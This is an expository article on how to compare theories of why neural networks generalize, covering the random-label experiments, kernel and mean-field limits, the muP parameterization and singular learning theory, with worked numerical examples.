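# How to judge between rival theories of neural network learning

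## What the theories try to explain and the standards for judging them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the object in the photograph. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples. Trained networks usually also do well on examples they were not trained on. There are several theories of why, but none is generally accepted. They use different quantities, cover different kinds of network and sometimes explain different things, so summarizing each theory is not enough to choose between them.

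### Training in miniature

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a learning system into four parts: the architecture (the form of the function), the data, an objective and a learning rule. The objective is usually a loss, a number that grows as the outputs fit the examples worse. The standard learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and every step moves the parameters a short way downhill:

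θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters before the step, θ′ for the parameters after it, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A single linear unit can show the problem that the theories address. It has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The only training example is the input (1, 2) with the target 5, and the loss is the squared error, (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient there is (−10, −20), so the first step leads to (0.5, 1) and an output of 2.5. The second leads to (0.75, 1.5) and an output of 3.75. The error halves with each step, and the parameters approach (1, 2), where the loss is zero.

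But the loss is also zero at (3, 1) and at (5, 0). For the new input (2, 1), the three solutions give 4, 7 and 10, and the training example does not help us choose among them. The solution that gradient descent reaches also depends on the starting point. From (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4), which gives 8.8 for the same input. This unit is overparameterized, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than training examples.

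The loss is an average over all the training examples. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from the whole training set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample at each step, which takes far less computation but makes the path noisy.

Generalization is performance on data not used in training, and researchers estimate it on a separate test set. The generalization gap is the difference between training and test performance. A network with 100% accuracy on its training images and 86% on test images has a gap of 14 percentage points.

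### The random-label experiment

Classical statistical learning theory ties the gap between training error and true error to the capacity of a model class, which is roughly how many different labelings of the data the class can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central result. If the capacity is finite and the training sample is large enough, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can match random plus-or-minus labels on average.

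Large networks have so much capacity that these guarantees become empty. The theorems then give no reason to expect the networks to succeed, though they don't imply failure either. In the mid-2010s there was still an obvious possible explanation for their success. SGD might only ever reach a small part of what the architecture can express, which would make the effective capacity low.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ruled that out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, without changing the architectures, the optimizer or its settings. With random labels, a network can learn nothing except the labels themselves, yet training still succeeded and took only somewhat longer. The table gives the networks' accuracies without explicit regularization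 (extra measures against overfitting). Inception and AlexNet are image networks, here in small versions, and the multilayer perceptron is a plain network with three hidden layers.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
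| Multilayer perceptron | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes would score 10%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. The effect of regularization did not support the older view either. With image cropping and a penalty on large weights, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on true labels, only about three points more than without them.

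VC dimension and Rademacher complexity depend on what a class of networks can fit, regardless of the labels. They therefore take the same value in both runs, and any bound on the gap derived from them must hold in both. Inception's gap on random labels is about 90 points, and a bound loose enough to allow that cannot explain why the gap on true labels was 14. Uniform stability, which measures how far the trained model can shift when one example changes, has the same problem because its definition also ignores the labels.

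Zhang and colleagues later turned this into a general test in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). If a measure has the same value for networks trained on natural and randomized data, it cannot be a good measure of generalization. So an explanation has to involve something that differs between the two cases, either the data or a property of the trained network that depends on the data.

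Such properties are not hard to find. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize, and that they train differently on noise than on real data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label experiment with three kinds of network and measures the rank of the inner layers, roughly the number of independent directions a layer uses. The rank is low with true labels and much higher with random labels. But low rank may be a by-product of the shared structure in real classes, accompanying generalization without causing it.

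Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement. The Alignment Forum post *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say* (2026) describes the next generation of bounds, which used the size of the trained weights and the margin, the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. Both quantities differ between real and random labels, as the test requires. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), then trained small networks on increasing numbers of handwritten digits and found that the bounds rose even as the test error fell.

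Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label experiment did not reveal a deep puzzle. The paper repeats the experiment on partly random labels with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that predates modern deep learning. The Gaussian process also fits every training label, and its test performance declines steadily as the share of random labels rises. Wilson adds that PAC-Bayes bounds, an older family of guarantees, pass the random-label test because they depend on which solutions were likely before training rather than on everything the model could fit. On this view, the experiment refuted a few popular measures but not the rest of the theory.

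That seems right about the measures, but the explanation is incomplete. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that PAC-Bayes compression bounds are tight only when the prior favors the solutions that fit the data. We still need to explain why real data meet this condition. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) similarly criticizes appeals to simplicity, arguing that the fit between the learned functions and the relevant features of the images matters, whether or not the functions count as simple.

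The models that theories must explain have also changed since 2016. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of its training text. It is not overparameterized and cannot memorize its whole training set. Why it learns patterns that carry over to new text is still an open question, and a theory that works only when parameters outnumber examples cannot explain it.

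### Five families of theory

Kernel limits describe infinitely wide networks under a scaling in which the parameters barely move during training and the internal features stay fixed. Training then reduces to regression with a fixed kernel, which measures similarity between inputs, and the network generalizes when the kernel suits the task. Mean-field theory also takes the width to infinity, but it scales down the network's output so that the neurons' parameters have to move and the features change. It describes the distribution of neurons instead of tracking each one.

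Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many parameter settings of a network can compute the same function, so good solutions form extended sets rather than isolated points. It measures how large a region of parameter settings around a solution fits the data nearly as well. In a Bayesian treatment, solutions with larger regions have an advantage over others that fit equally well.

Implicit bias accounts attribute generalization to the training procedure, which reaches some solutions and not others with the same loss, as gradient descent from zero reached (1, 2) above. The network generalizes if the solutions that training reaches also tend to predict new data correctly. Compression accounts tie generalization to description length, the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the data given that model. A network that has learned a rule gives a shorter total description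 than one that has memorized each label, and these accounts hold that the shorter description makes success on new data likely.

In all five theories, the data can affect the outcome, so the random-label experiment alone does not rule out any of them, and we need other standards to judge between them.

### Standards for comparing theories

The usual starting point is a list of five criteria by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn regarded them as a shared basis for choosing between theories but not a procedure that settles the choice, because each criterion is imprecise and they can conflict.

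A theory is accurate when its consequences agree with the results of existing experiments. Kernel theory closely predicts the test error of linearized networks, but Simon and colleagues note that it often overstates how much data an ordinary network needs. A theory is consistent when it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories of related matters. For instance, a general theory of training should agree with the known exact solutions for deep linear networks, which are networks without the nonlinear steps.

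A theory has broad scope if its consequences extend far beyond the observations it was first meant to explain. A theory based on image classifiers has broader scope if it also holds for language models. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) warn against narrow hypotheses made to fit a single curiosity. One of their examples is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the parameter count grows. Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, so a hypothesis that explains only double descent has little bearing on practice.

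For Kuhn, a simple theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused. A single rule, such as "training ends at the fit with the smallest weights", would be simpler than a separate explanation for every dataset. The simplicity of a theory is different from the simplicity of the function that a network learns, since a very complicated theory may hold that networks learn simple functions. A fruitful theory reveals new phenomena, or unnoticed relations among known ones. For example, calculations about infinitely wide networks led researchers to distinguish lazy training, in which features barely change, from rich training, in which they change substantially. Researchers then found both in networks of finite width.

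Unification is a further standard, though it is not a separate entry on Kuhn's list. A theory unifies several facts when it derives them from one set of assumptions, where each fact previously had its own explanation. Unification differs from scope, because a theory can cover many facts by adding special assumptions for different cases. Wilson attempts unification by proposing that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions can explain double descent, the success of overparameterized models and their ability to fit noise while still predicting well on new data.

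A theory makes a novel prediction when it implies a result that played no part in building it, even if that result was already known. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues published the test error of networks at every level of label noise. A theory built without using those results would still make a novel prediction if it yielded them today.

Other lists of standards exist. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws on four philosophical accounts, including Kuhn's, to assess explanations of what goes on inside trained networks. Simon and colleagues want a theory of learning to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "humble" they mean explicit about where the theory stops working, which is a sensible demand of results about infinite width. Usefulness is different from truth because, as Jeffares and van der Schaar observe, two explanations can be equally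 accurate while only one helps anybody train a better network.

The order in which one applies the standards matters, because a mistake early on can waste everything after it:

1. State what each theory claims, for which networks, and under which assumptions.
2. Decide whether two theories compete at all. Accounts of different regimes, or answers to different questions, can both be true.
3. Check that the quantities in each theory are well defined. Flatness, a popular measure of how gently the loss rises around a solution, ran into trouble here.
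4. Look for experiments on which the remaining rivals disagree.
5. Separate results that a theory predicted from results that its builders already had in hand, and give most credit to predictions that would probably have failed if the theory were false.
6. Compare scope, unification, simplicity and fruitfulness, and only then combine everything into a verdict.

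## What the kernel and mean-field theories claim

The kernel and mean-field theories both describe networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. A hidden layer is a row of neurons between the input and the output, and its width is the number of neurons in it. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, called the activation. The features of an input are the values the hidden neurons compute from it. The two theories differ in how they scale the network's output as the width grows.

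### From a network to a kernel

Kernel theory begins by replacing the network with a straight-line approximation. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x, and θ₀ for the parameters before training. As long as the parameters stay close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of slopes of the output, not of the loss, with respect to each parameter. The right-hand side is the linearized network. It is linear in the parameters but can still be a complicated function of x, because the slopes depend nonlinearly on x.

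Now train the linearized network on m examples, with half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the parameters move almost continuously:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

Each example moves the parameters along its own list of slopes, in proportion to its error. The output on any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set, then changes at the rate ∇f(x; θ₀) · dθ/dt. This gives

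df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). It measures how much correcting the output on x′ also shifts the output on x. The equation no longer contains the parameters, so we can follow training through the outputs alone.

Let G be the m × m table of kernel values between the training inputs, and δ the list of training errors. Then dδ/dt = −Gδ, which has the solution δ(t) = exp(−Gt) δ(0). If G is invertible, every training error shrinks to zero and the output on a new input ends at

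f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ (y − f₀)

Here k(x) contains the kernel values between x and the training inputs, y contains the targets, and f₀ is the network's output before training. If that initial output is zero everywhere, only k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y remains. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts a new value by combining known values according to how similar their inputs are to the new one.

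We can check the formula on the linear unit with the training input (1, 2) and the target 5. The unit is linear in its parameters, so the formula is exact and K is the inner product of two inputs. The inner product of (1, 2) with itself is 5, and that of (2, 1) with (1, 2) is 4. Starting from zero, the prediction for (2, 1) is 4 × 5/5 = 4. Starting from the parameters (4, 0), the initial outputs are 8 on (2, 1) and 4 on (1, 2), so the prediction for (2, 1) is 8 + (4/5)(5 − 4) = 8.8. Gradient descent gave the same two predictions.

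The solution also determines which errors shrink first. Any set of training errors is a sum of patterns, each of which G multiplies by its own factor λ, and the error along each pattern decays as exp(−λt). For 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest factors were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the leading pattern, which is almost a constant, decays about 42 times as fast as the error along the next. Random labels spread the error over all the patterns, including the slow ones, so in this theory they should take longer to fit. They did in the random-label experiment, although its networks were not in the kernel limit.

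The equation for the linearized network also holds for a real network, with the slopes taken at the current parameters. The kernel therefore depends on the random starting values and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as width goes to infinity, the initial kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial parameters, and that the kernel stays fixed for any set length of training. They also compared networks with widths of 500 and 10,000, using ten random starts each and 200 training steps. The kernel of the narrower networks varied more between starts and grew visibly during training, while the kernel of the wider ones barely changed.

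### How the output factor sets the size of weight changes

It may seem odd that a network can learn while its parameters hardly move. A network with a single hidden layer of N neurons, usually called a two-layer network, shows how this works:

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

Here σ is the activation, wᵢ is the vector of input weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its output weight and s is a scaling factor. The weights start at random values of order one, so their size does not depend on N. In this example, N = 10,000.

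Kernel theory uses s = 1/√N, or 0.01. The random signs mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of √N = 100 and the output starts at order one. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is about 0.01, so with a learning rate and an error of order one, a training step moves each weight by about 0.01. Each of these movements changes the output by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the changes add up instead of canceling, and 10,000 of them change the output by about 1.

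The linearized network leaves out terms that depend on the squares of the movements. These terms add up to at most about 0.01 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01²). They shrink further as the width grows, so the linear approximation becomes exact.

Mean-field theory uses s = 1/N, or 0.0001, so the output starts at about 0.01. At a learning rate of order one, each weight would move by only 0.0001 and the output would hardly change, so the theory also multiplies the learning rate by N. Each weight now moves by order one, and the output changes by 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1, as before. The squared terms also contribute about 1, so the linear approximation fails. The features change along with the output.

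### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training lazy when a model follows its linearization throughout. Rich training is the opposite. They argued that laziness comes from the scale of the output rather than from width or overparameterization.

If a smooth model starts with an output of zero and its output is multiplied by a large number α, a small change in the parameters has a large effect, so the model can correct its errors without its parameters moving far. Over a fixed training time, the parameters move by an amount proportional to 1/α, and the gap between the model and its linearization also shrinks as 1/α. The argument applies to any smooth model, with or without neurons and layers, including one with fewer parameters than training examples.

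For the squared error, Chizat and colleagues derived a sufficient condition for lazy training:

κ = (initial error) × (curvature of the output in the parameters) / (slope of the output in the parameters)² ≪ 1

In the two-layer network, the average κ is at most about 1/√N + 1/(sN). With s = 1/√N, both terms shrink to zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With s = 1/N, the second term stays at 1 at any width. The borderline is therefore 1/N, and any s that shrinks more slowly than this leads to lazy training once the network is wide enough.

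The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons with two-dimensional inputs was trained to match a network of three neurons. They multiplied the larger network's averaged output by α. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. With α = 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

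### The network as a moving distribution

With s = 1/N, the output is an average over neurons, and their order does not matter. We can therefore describe the network by the distribution ρ of its neurons' parameters. If φ(x; θ) is the output of one neuron whose parameters are θ = (a, w), the network's output is

f(x) = ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ(dθ)

Several groups turned this idea into a theory of training in 2018. The derivation is easiest to follow in Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Expanding the mean squared error gives

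loss = constant + 2 ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ∫∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′)

with V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)], where E is the average over the data. V is low for a neuron whose output agrees with the target, and U is high for two neurons with similar outputs. Each neuron moves downhill on the combined surface Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′), so the distribution follows the equation

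∂ρ/∂t = 2 ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

Equations of this form also describe the density of a flowing gas. The neurons correspond to the gas particles, which move continuously and never appear or vanish. The surface changes as the neurons move, because Ψ depends on where all the other neurons are.

*Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) derives a limit of this kind by letting the width and the number of SGD steps grow together. It describes the limit as a law of large numbers and shows that the trained parameters become statistically independent in it. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) also treats the neurons as interacting particles.

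The loss is convex as a function of ρ, so it has no bad local minima. Training can still fail, because the neurons have to move gradually to reach a better distribution. Mei and colleagues built an example of this failure. A network of 800 neurons, using an activation that falls before it rises, had to separate two clouds of points with the same center but different spreads. Training ended with a low error from one initial scale of the weights and a high error from another, and the equation predicted both outcomes.

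Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions that exclude such failures. A neuron's output must scale as a fixed power of some of its parameters, as it does with the output weight a. Roughly speaking, the initial neurons must also cover every direction. Under these and some technical conditions, if the distribution of neurons converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. The theorem does not give the number of neurons or the training time needed. In a small test with a target network of 4 neurons, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

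Mean-field training also has a kernel. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, credit Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden with first showing that the errors follow the same kind of equation as in kernel theory, but with a kernel computed from the current distribution of neurons:

H(x, x′) = ∫ ∇φ(x; θ) · ∇φ(x′; θ) ρ(dθ)

The kernel changes as the neurons move. If we multiply the output by a large factor α, the kernel changes more slowly relative to the errors. The three researchers showed that the gap between this process and training with a frozen kernel is at most a multiple of D^(3/2)t²/α, where D is the number of parameters per neuron and t is time measured on the scale at which the errors shrink. Training therefore approaches the kernel limit as α grows. At a given α, the frozen kernel describes the beginning of training best.

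### One family of infinite-width limits

The factors 1/√N and 1/N are two choices among many, and the choice can differ at each layer of a deep network. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies the possibilities by three kinds of exponent. Each layer's weights are N^(−a) times its trainable values, which start with a standard deviation of N^(−b). The learning rate is proportional to N^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ between layers.

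Some choices are useless, because values inside the network grow without bound as it widens or because the output never changes. For all the others, Yang and Hu proved that in the infinite-width limit either the features change or training follows a fixed kernel, but not both. They call this result the Dynamical Dichotomy. The outcome depends on a number r, calculated from the exponents. The features change by about N^(−r), so in the limit they still change if r = 0 and stay fixed if r is positive.

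| Parameterization | a (input / hidden / output layer) | b (input / hidden / output layer) | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / ½ / ½ | 1 | ½ |
| NTK | 0 / ½ / ½ | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0 / none / 1 | 0 / none / 0 | −1 | 0 |
| muP | −½ / 0 / ½ | ½ / ½ / ½ | 0 | 0 |

The standard parameterization, the default in the PyTorch library, falls on the kernel side. Under it, a network's features would change less and less during training as the network got wider. Ordinary networks can still learn features because their width is finite.

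Yang and Hu's result is stronger because they defined kernel training by the equation for the outputs rather than by the absence of feature change. A theory that adds higher-order corrections to the kernel equation, for example, cannot be the exact infinite-width limit of any network in the family.

### Deriving the muP rule

The last row of the table is the maximal update parameterization (muP), which Yang and Hu designed so that every layer keeps learning as the network widens. They explain it with a network that has two hidden layers, h = Px and g = Wh, an output f = v · g, and no activation functions. In the standard parameterization, the entries of h start at order one, and the entries of W and v start at about 1/√N.

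Train only the middle matrix W, for one step with learning rate η, and let χ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The step changes W by −ηχ v hᵀ. On the same input, the features and the output then change by

Δg = −ηχ (h · h) v and Δf = −ηχ (h · h)(v · v)

The product h · h is a sum of N squares of order one, so it is about N. The product v · v is a sum of N squares of about 1/N, so it is about 1. The output therefore changes by about ηN, and to keep this change bounded as N grows, we need a learning rate η of at most about 1/N. The entries of g then change by about (1/N) × N × (1/√N) = 1/√N. This is 0.01 at a width of 10,000 and goes to zero as the width goes to infinity.

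muP divides the output by √N, so that f = v · g/√N. The step in W becomes smaller by the same factor. The changes are now

Δg = −ηχ (h · h) v/√N and Δf = −ηχ (h · h)(v · v)/N

The features and the output both change by about the learning rate η, so when η is of order one, they change by order one at every width N. This requires the output to start near zero, at about 1/√N. Yang and Hu proved that the output must start near zero in every feature-learning limit in their family.

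The input layer needs a separate correction. The slope of the output with respect to each entry of h is now only about 1/N, so training P directly would barely change h. muP therefore sets P = √N p, where p is a trainable matrix whose entries start at about 1/√N, so P starts at the same size as before. The slope with respect to p is √N times the slope with respect to P, and each change in p is multiplied by √N in P. Together these make the step in P N times larger, so h changes by order one.

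For a network with one hidden layer, muP is the mean-field scaling written differently. Lowering every a by ½, raising every b by ½ and raising c by 1 turns the mean-field row of the table into the muP row without changing how the function trains. Yang and Hu also checked the predicted learning rates on CIFAR-10 with networks of two hidden layers. The largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/N in the standard parameterization but stayed constant in muP. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) derived the rule for Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts each parameter's step size, and proposed using it to apply settings tuned on small models to large ones. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the whole classification to adaptive optimizers.

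With no activation functions and only W trained, the example's output follows a fixed kernel even though its features change. The dichotomy seems to exclude this, but the theorem does not cover the case because its proof requires the activation to be tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) or a smooth version of ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for other nonlinear activations but did not prove it.

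### What each theory forbids

According to kernel theory, the similarity between the features of two inputs is the same after training as before. So if we pretrain a network on one task, then keep its features and train a new output layer for another task, the result can be no better than with random features. Yang and Hu proved that this remains true in the kernel limit even if we train the whole network on the second task. When they computed the kernel limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns to represent words as vectors, the vectors for US cities and states were essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, cities and states separated into groups.

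For squared error, the theory also gives a formula for the final predictions, f∞, which depends only on the kernel, the training data and the initial outputs. Across random initializations, the trained network's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, with zero variance only on the training inputs.

Feature-learning limits predict no such spread. The output at every step is deterministic, so two infinitely wide networks that see the same examples in the same order must compute the same function, whatever their random starting weights. Mean-field theory also predicts that once a network is wide enough, making it wider has no further effect, because N does not appear in the equation for ρ.

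The theories also differ in what they imply about generalization. Kernel theory gives an explicit predictor, while the mean-field equation allows useful features to form but does not by itself guarantee them. The approximation theorems of Mei, Montanari and Nguyen assume that training never uses an example twice. The loss in their equation is then the expected error on new data, so the theorems do not explain why a network that has memorized its training set can still do well on a test set.

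### When the limits are exact

The kernel description is exact at any width for a model that is linear in its parameters, but for other networks it is exact only in the limit of infinite width. The proof by Jacot and colleagues requires an activation with a bounded second derivative and a training time that stays fixed as the width grows, and it takes the layers to infinite width one after another rather than together. The result probably holds without the smoothness condition, since their experiments used ReLU, which violates it, and still approached the predicted limit. The description can also be approximately right where no theorem applies. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, keeps it close to its linearization.

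The mean-field equation is exact for two-layer networks as the width goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. The 2018 theorem by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen assumes bounded activations and requires the number of neurons to be much larger than D, the number of parameters per neuron. The 2019 paper by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari removed the width requirement and allowed unbounded output weights, but the step size must still be much smaller than 1/D. In both papers, the error bound grows at least exponentially with training time. The guarantees are therefore useful only when training reaches a good solution quickly, although the equation may stay accurate for longer than anyone has proved.

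Depth is a further limitation. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extended the theory to several hidden layers, but this was difficult because the limit depends on whole paths of weights from the input to the output. Yang and Hu's method covers any fixed depth with the usual Gaussian initialization, as long as the number of training steps does not grow with the width. If the networks also become infinitely deep, a scaling must again be chosen. Simon and colleagues report that multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth gives qualitatively different solutions in realistic architectures, and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

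## What singular learning theory claims

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible parameter settings and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Kernel and mean-field theory instead follow a network's parameters as training changes them. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing singular learning theory around 2001. Its main result is a formula for how heavily a Bayesian learner penalizes complexity. For neural networks, this penalty can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

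### Many settings for one function

Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged at every parameter setting. Other changes preserve the function only at some settings. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value. If two neurons have identical input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters. The parameters of a four-neuron network can therefore vary in more ways without changing its function when three neurons could compute that function than when all four are necessary.

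Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters affects the predictions to first order. All other models are singular. One very small singular model has a single linear hidden neuron, with weights a and b, and outputs abx for input x. If the correct output is always zero, the best settings are those with ab = 0, which form two crossing lines. At the crossing point, we can change either a or b without changing the output, but not both at once.

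To see why this matters, let L_n(θ) be the average loss on n examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. The learner starts with a prior distribution π(θ) over the parameters. The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(θ)) π(θ) dθ

A low free energy means that the model as a whole gives the data a high probability. Restricting the integral to one region of parameter space gives that region's free energy, F_n. The region's share of the posterior, the learner's distribution over parameters after seeing the data, is proportional to exp(−F_n).

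In a regular model, the loss around the best setting is a quadratic bowl. The settings that remain plausible after n examples have an excess loss of about 1/n or less, so the plausible part of the bowl is about 1/√n wide in each of the d directions. Its volume is about n^(−d/2), and taking the negative logarithm gives a penalty of (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard penalty for complexity. In the model abx, however, the plausible region does not shrink along the two lines, so the loss is not a quadratic bowl and this calculation does not apply. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) treats the BIC as invalid for singular models.

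### The free energy formula

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the formula that replaces it:

F_n = nL_n(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

Here θ₀ is a best setting, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Both λ and m come from the volume V(ε) of the settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) becomes proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearly optimal settings remain. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which recovers the BIC. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 if the prior is nonzero at the best settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that simplicity in this theory means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

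The table compares two excess losses, a² + b² and a²b², for parameters between −1 and 1 with a uniform prior. The last row comes from calculating the integral directly, leaving out sampling noise.

| | a² + b² | a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| Area with excess loss below ε | πε | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) |
| Share of the square at ε = 0.001 | 0.08% | 14% |
| λ and m | 1 and 1 | ½ and 2 |
| Penalty from the formula at n = 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.5 |
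| Penalty from the full integral | 7.1 | 2.1 |

Both models have two parameters, so the BIC penalty is 6.9 for each. According to the formula, a region shaped like a²b² gets about 220 times as much posterior probability as one shaped like a² + b² with the same minimum loss. The full integral gives about 160 times as much, because it includes the bounded remainder that the formula omits.

The link to generalization takes one more step. The expected loss on the next example equals the expected free energy for n + 1 examples minus that for n. The term nL contributes L, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, so

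expected loss on new data ≈ L(θ₀) + λ/n

where L is the expected loss. At n = 1,000 the excess is about 0.001 for a² + b² and half that for a²b². The result applies to a learner that averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior.

The theorems require the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack. They also require the variation of the loss between examples to shrink quickly enough near the best settings. Watanabe shows that this second condition holds if the model is regular or if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Otherwise it can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently. No network reproduces the distribution of photographs or English text exactly, so the condition may well usually fail in practice.

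### Why coordinates do not matter

λ stays the same when we describe the same model with new parameters, provided the change of coordinates and its inverse are both smooth. Near a solution, such a change multiplies every small volume, and therefore V(ε), by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This adds only a bounded amount to log V(ε). Since λ is the limit of log V(ε)/log ε, and log ε goes to minus infinity, the limit doesn't change. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Local Learning Coefficient* for the local version of λ that researchers measure in networks.

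For example, substituting a = 10u turns a² + b² into 100u² + b². The curvature along u is 100 times the curvature along a, and the area with excess loss below ε falls from πε to πε/10. But halving ε still halves the area, so λ remains 1.

The inverse has to be smooth as well. Setting a = u³ matches every a with exactly one u, but the slope of u³ is zero at the origin, so the inverse is not smooth there. The substitution turns the loss a² into u⁶ and lowers the learning coefficient λ from ½ to 1/6. Two models can therefore express the same functions and have different learning coefficients.

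### Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. For a trained network, Lau and colleagues count only the nearly optimal parameter settings close to w*, the setting that training reached. This gives the local learning coefficient, which is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when we halve an already small tolerance for error.

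Their estimate builds on Watanabe's method in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012):

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The average is over settings drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) times a factor that keeps them close to w*. This works because, if volume grows as ε^λ, then nβ times the excess loss, written t, has a probability density proportional to t^(λ−1)e^(−t), whose mean is λ. For a² + b² with n = 1,000, nβ is about 145 and the average excess loss is 0.0069, so their product is 1.

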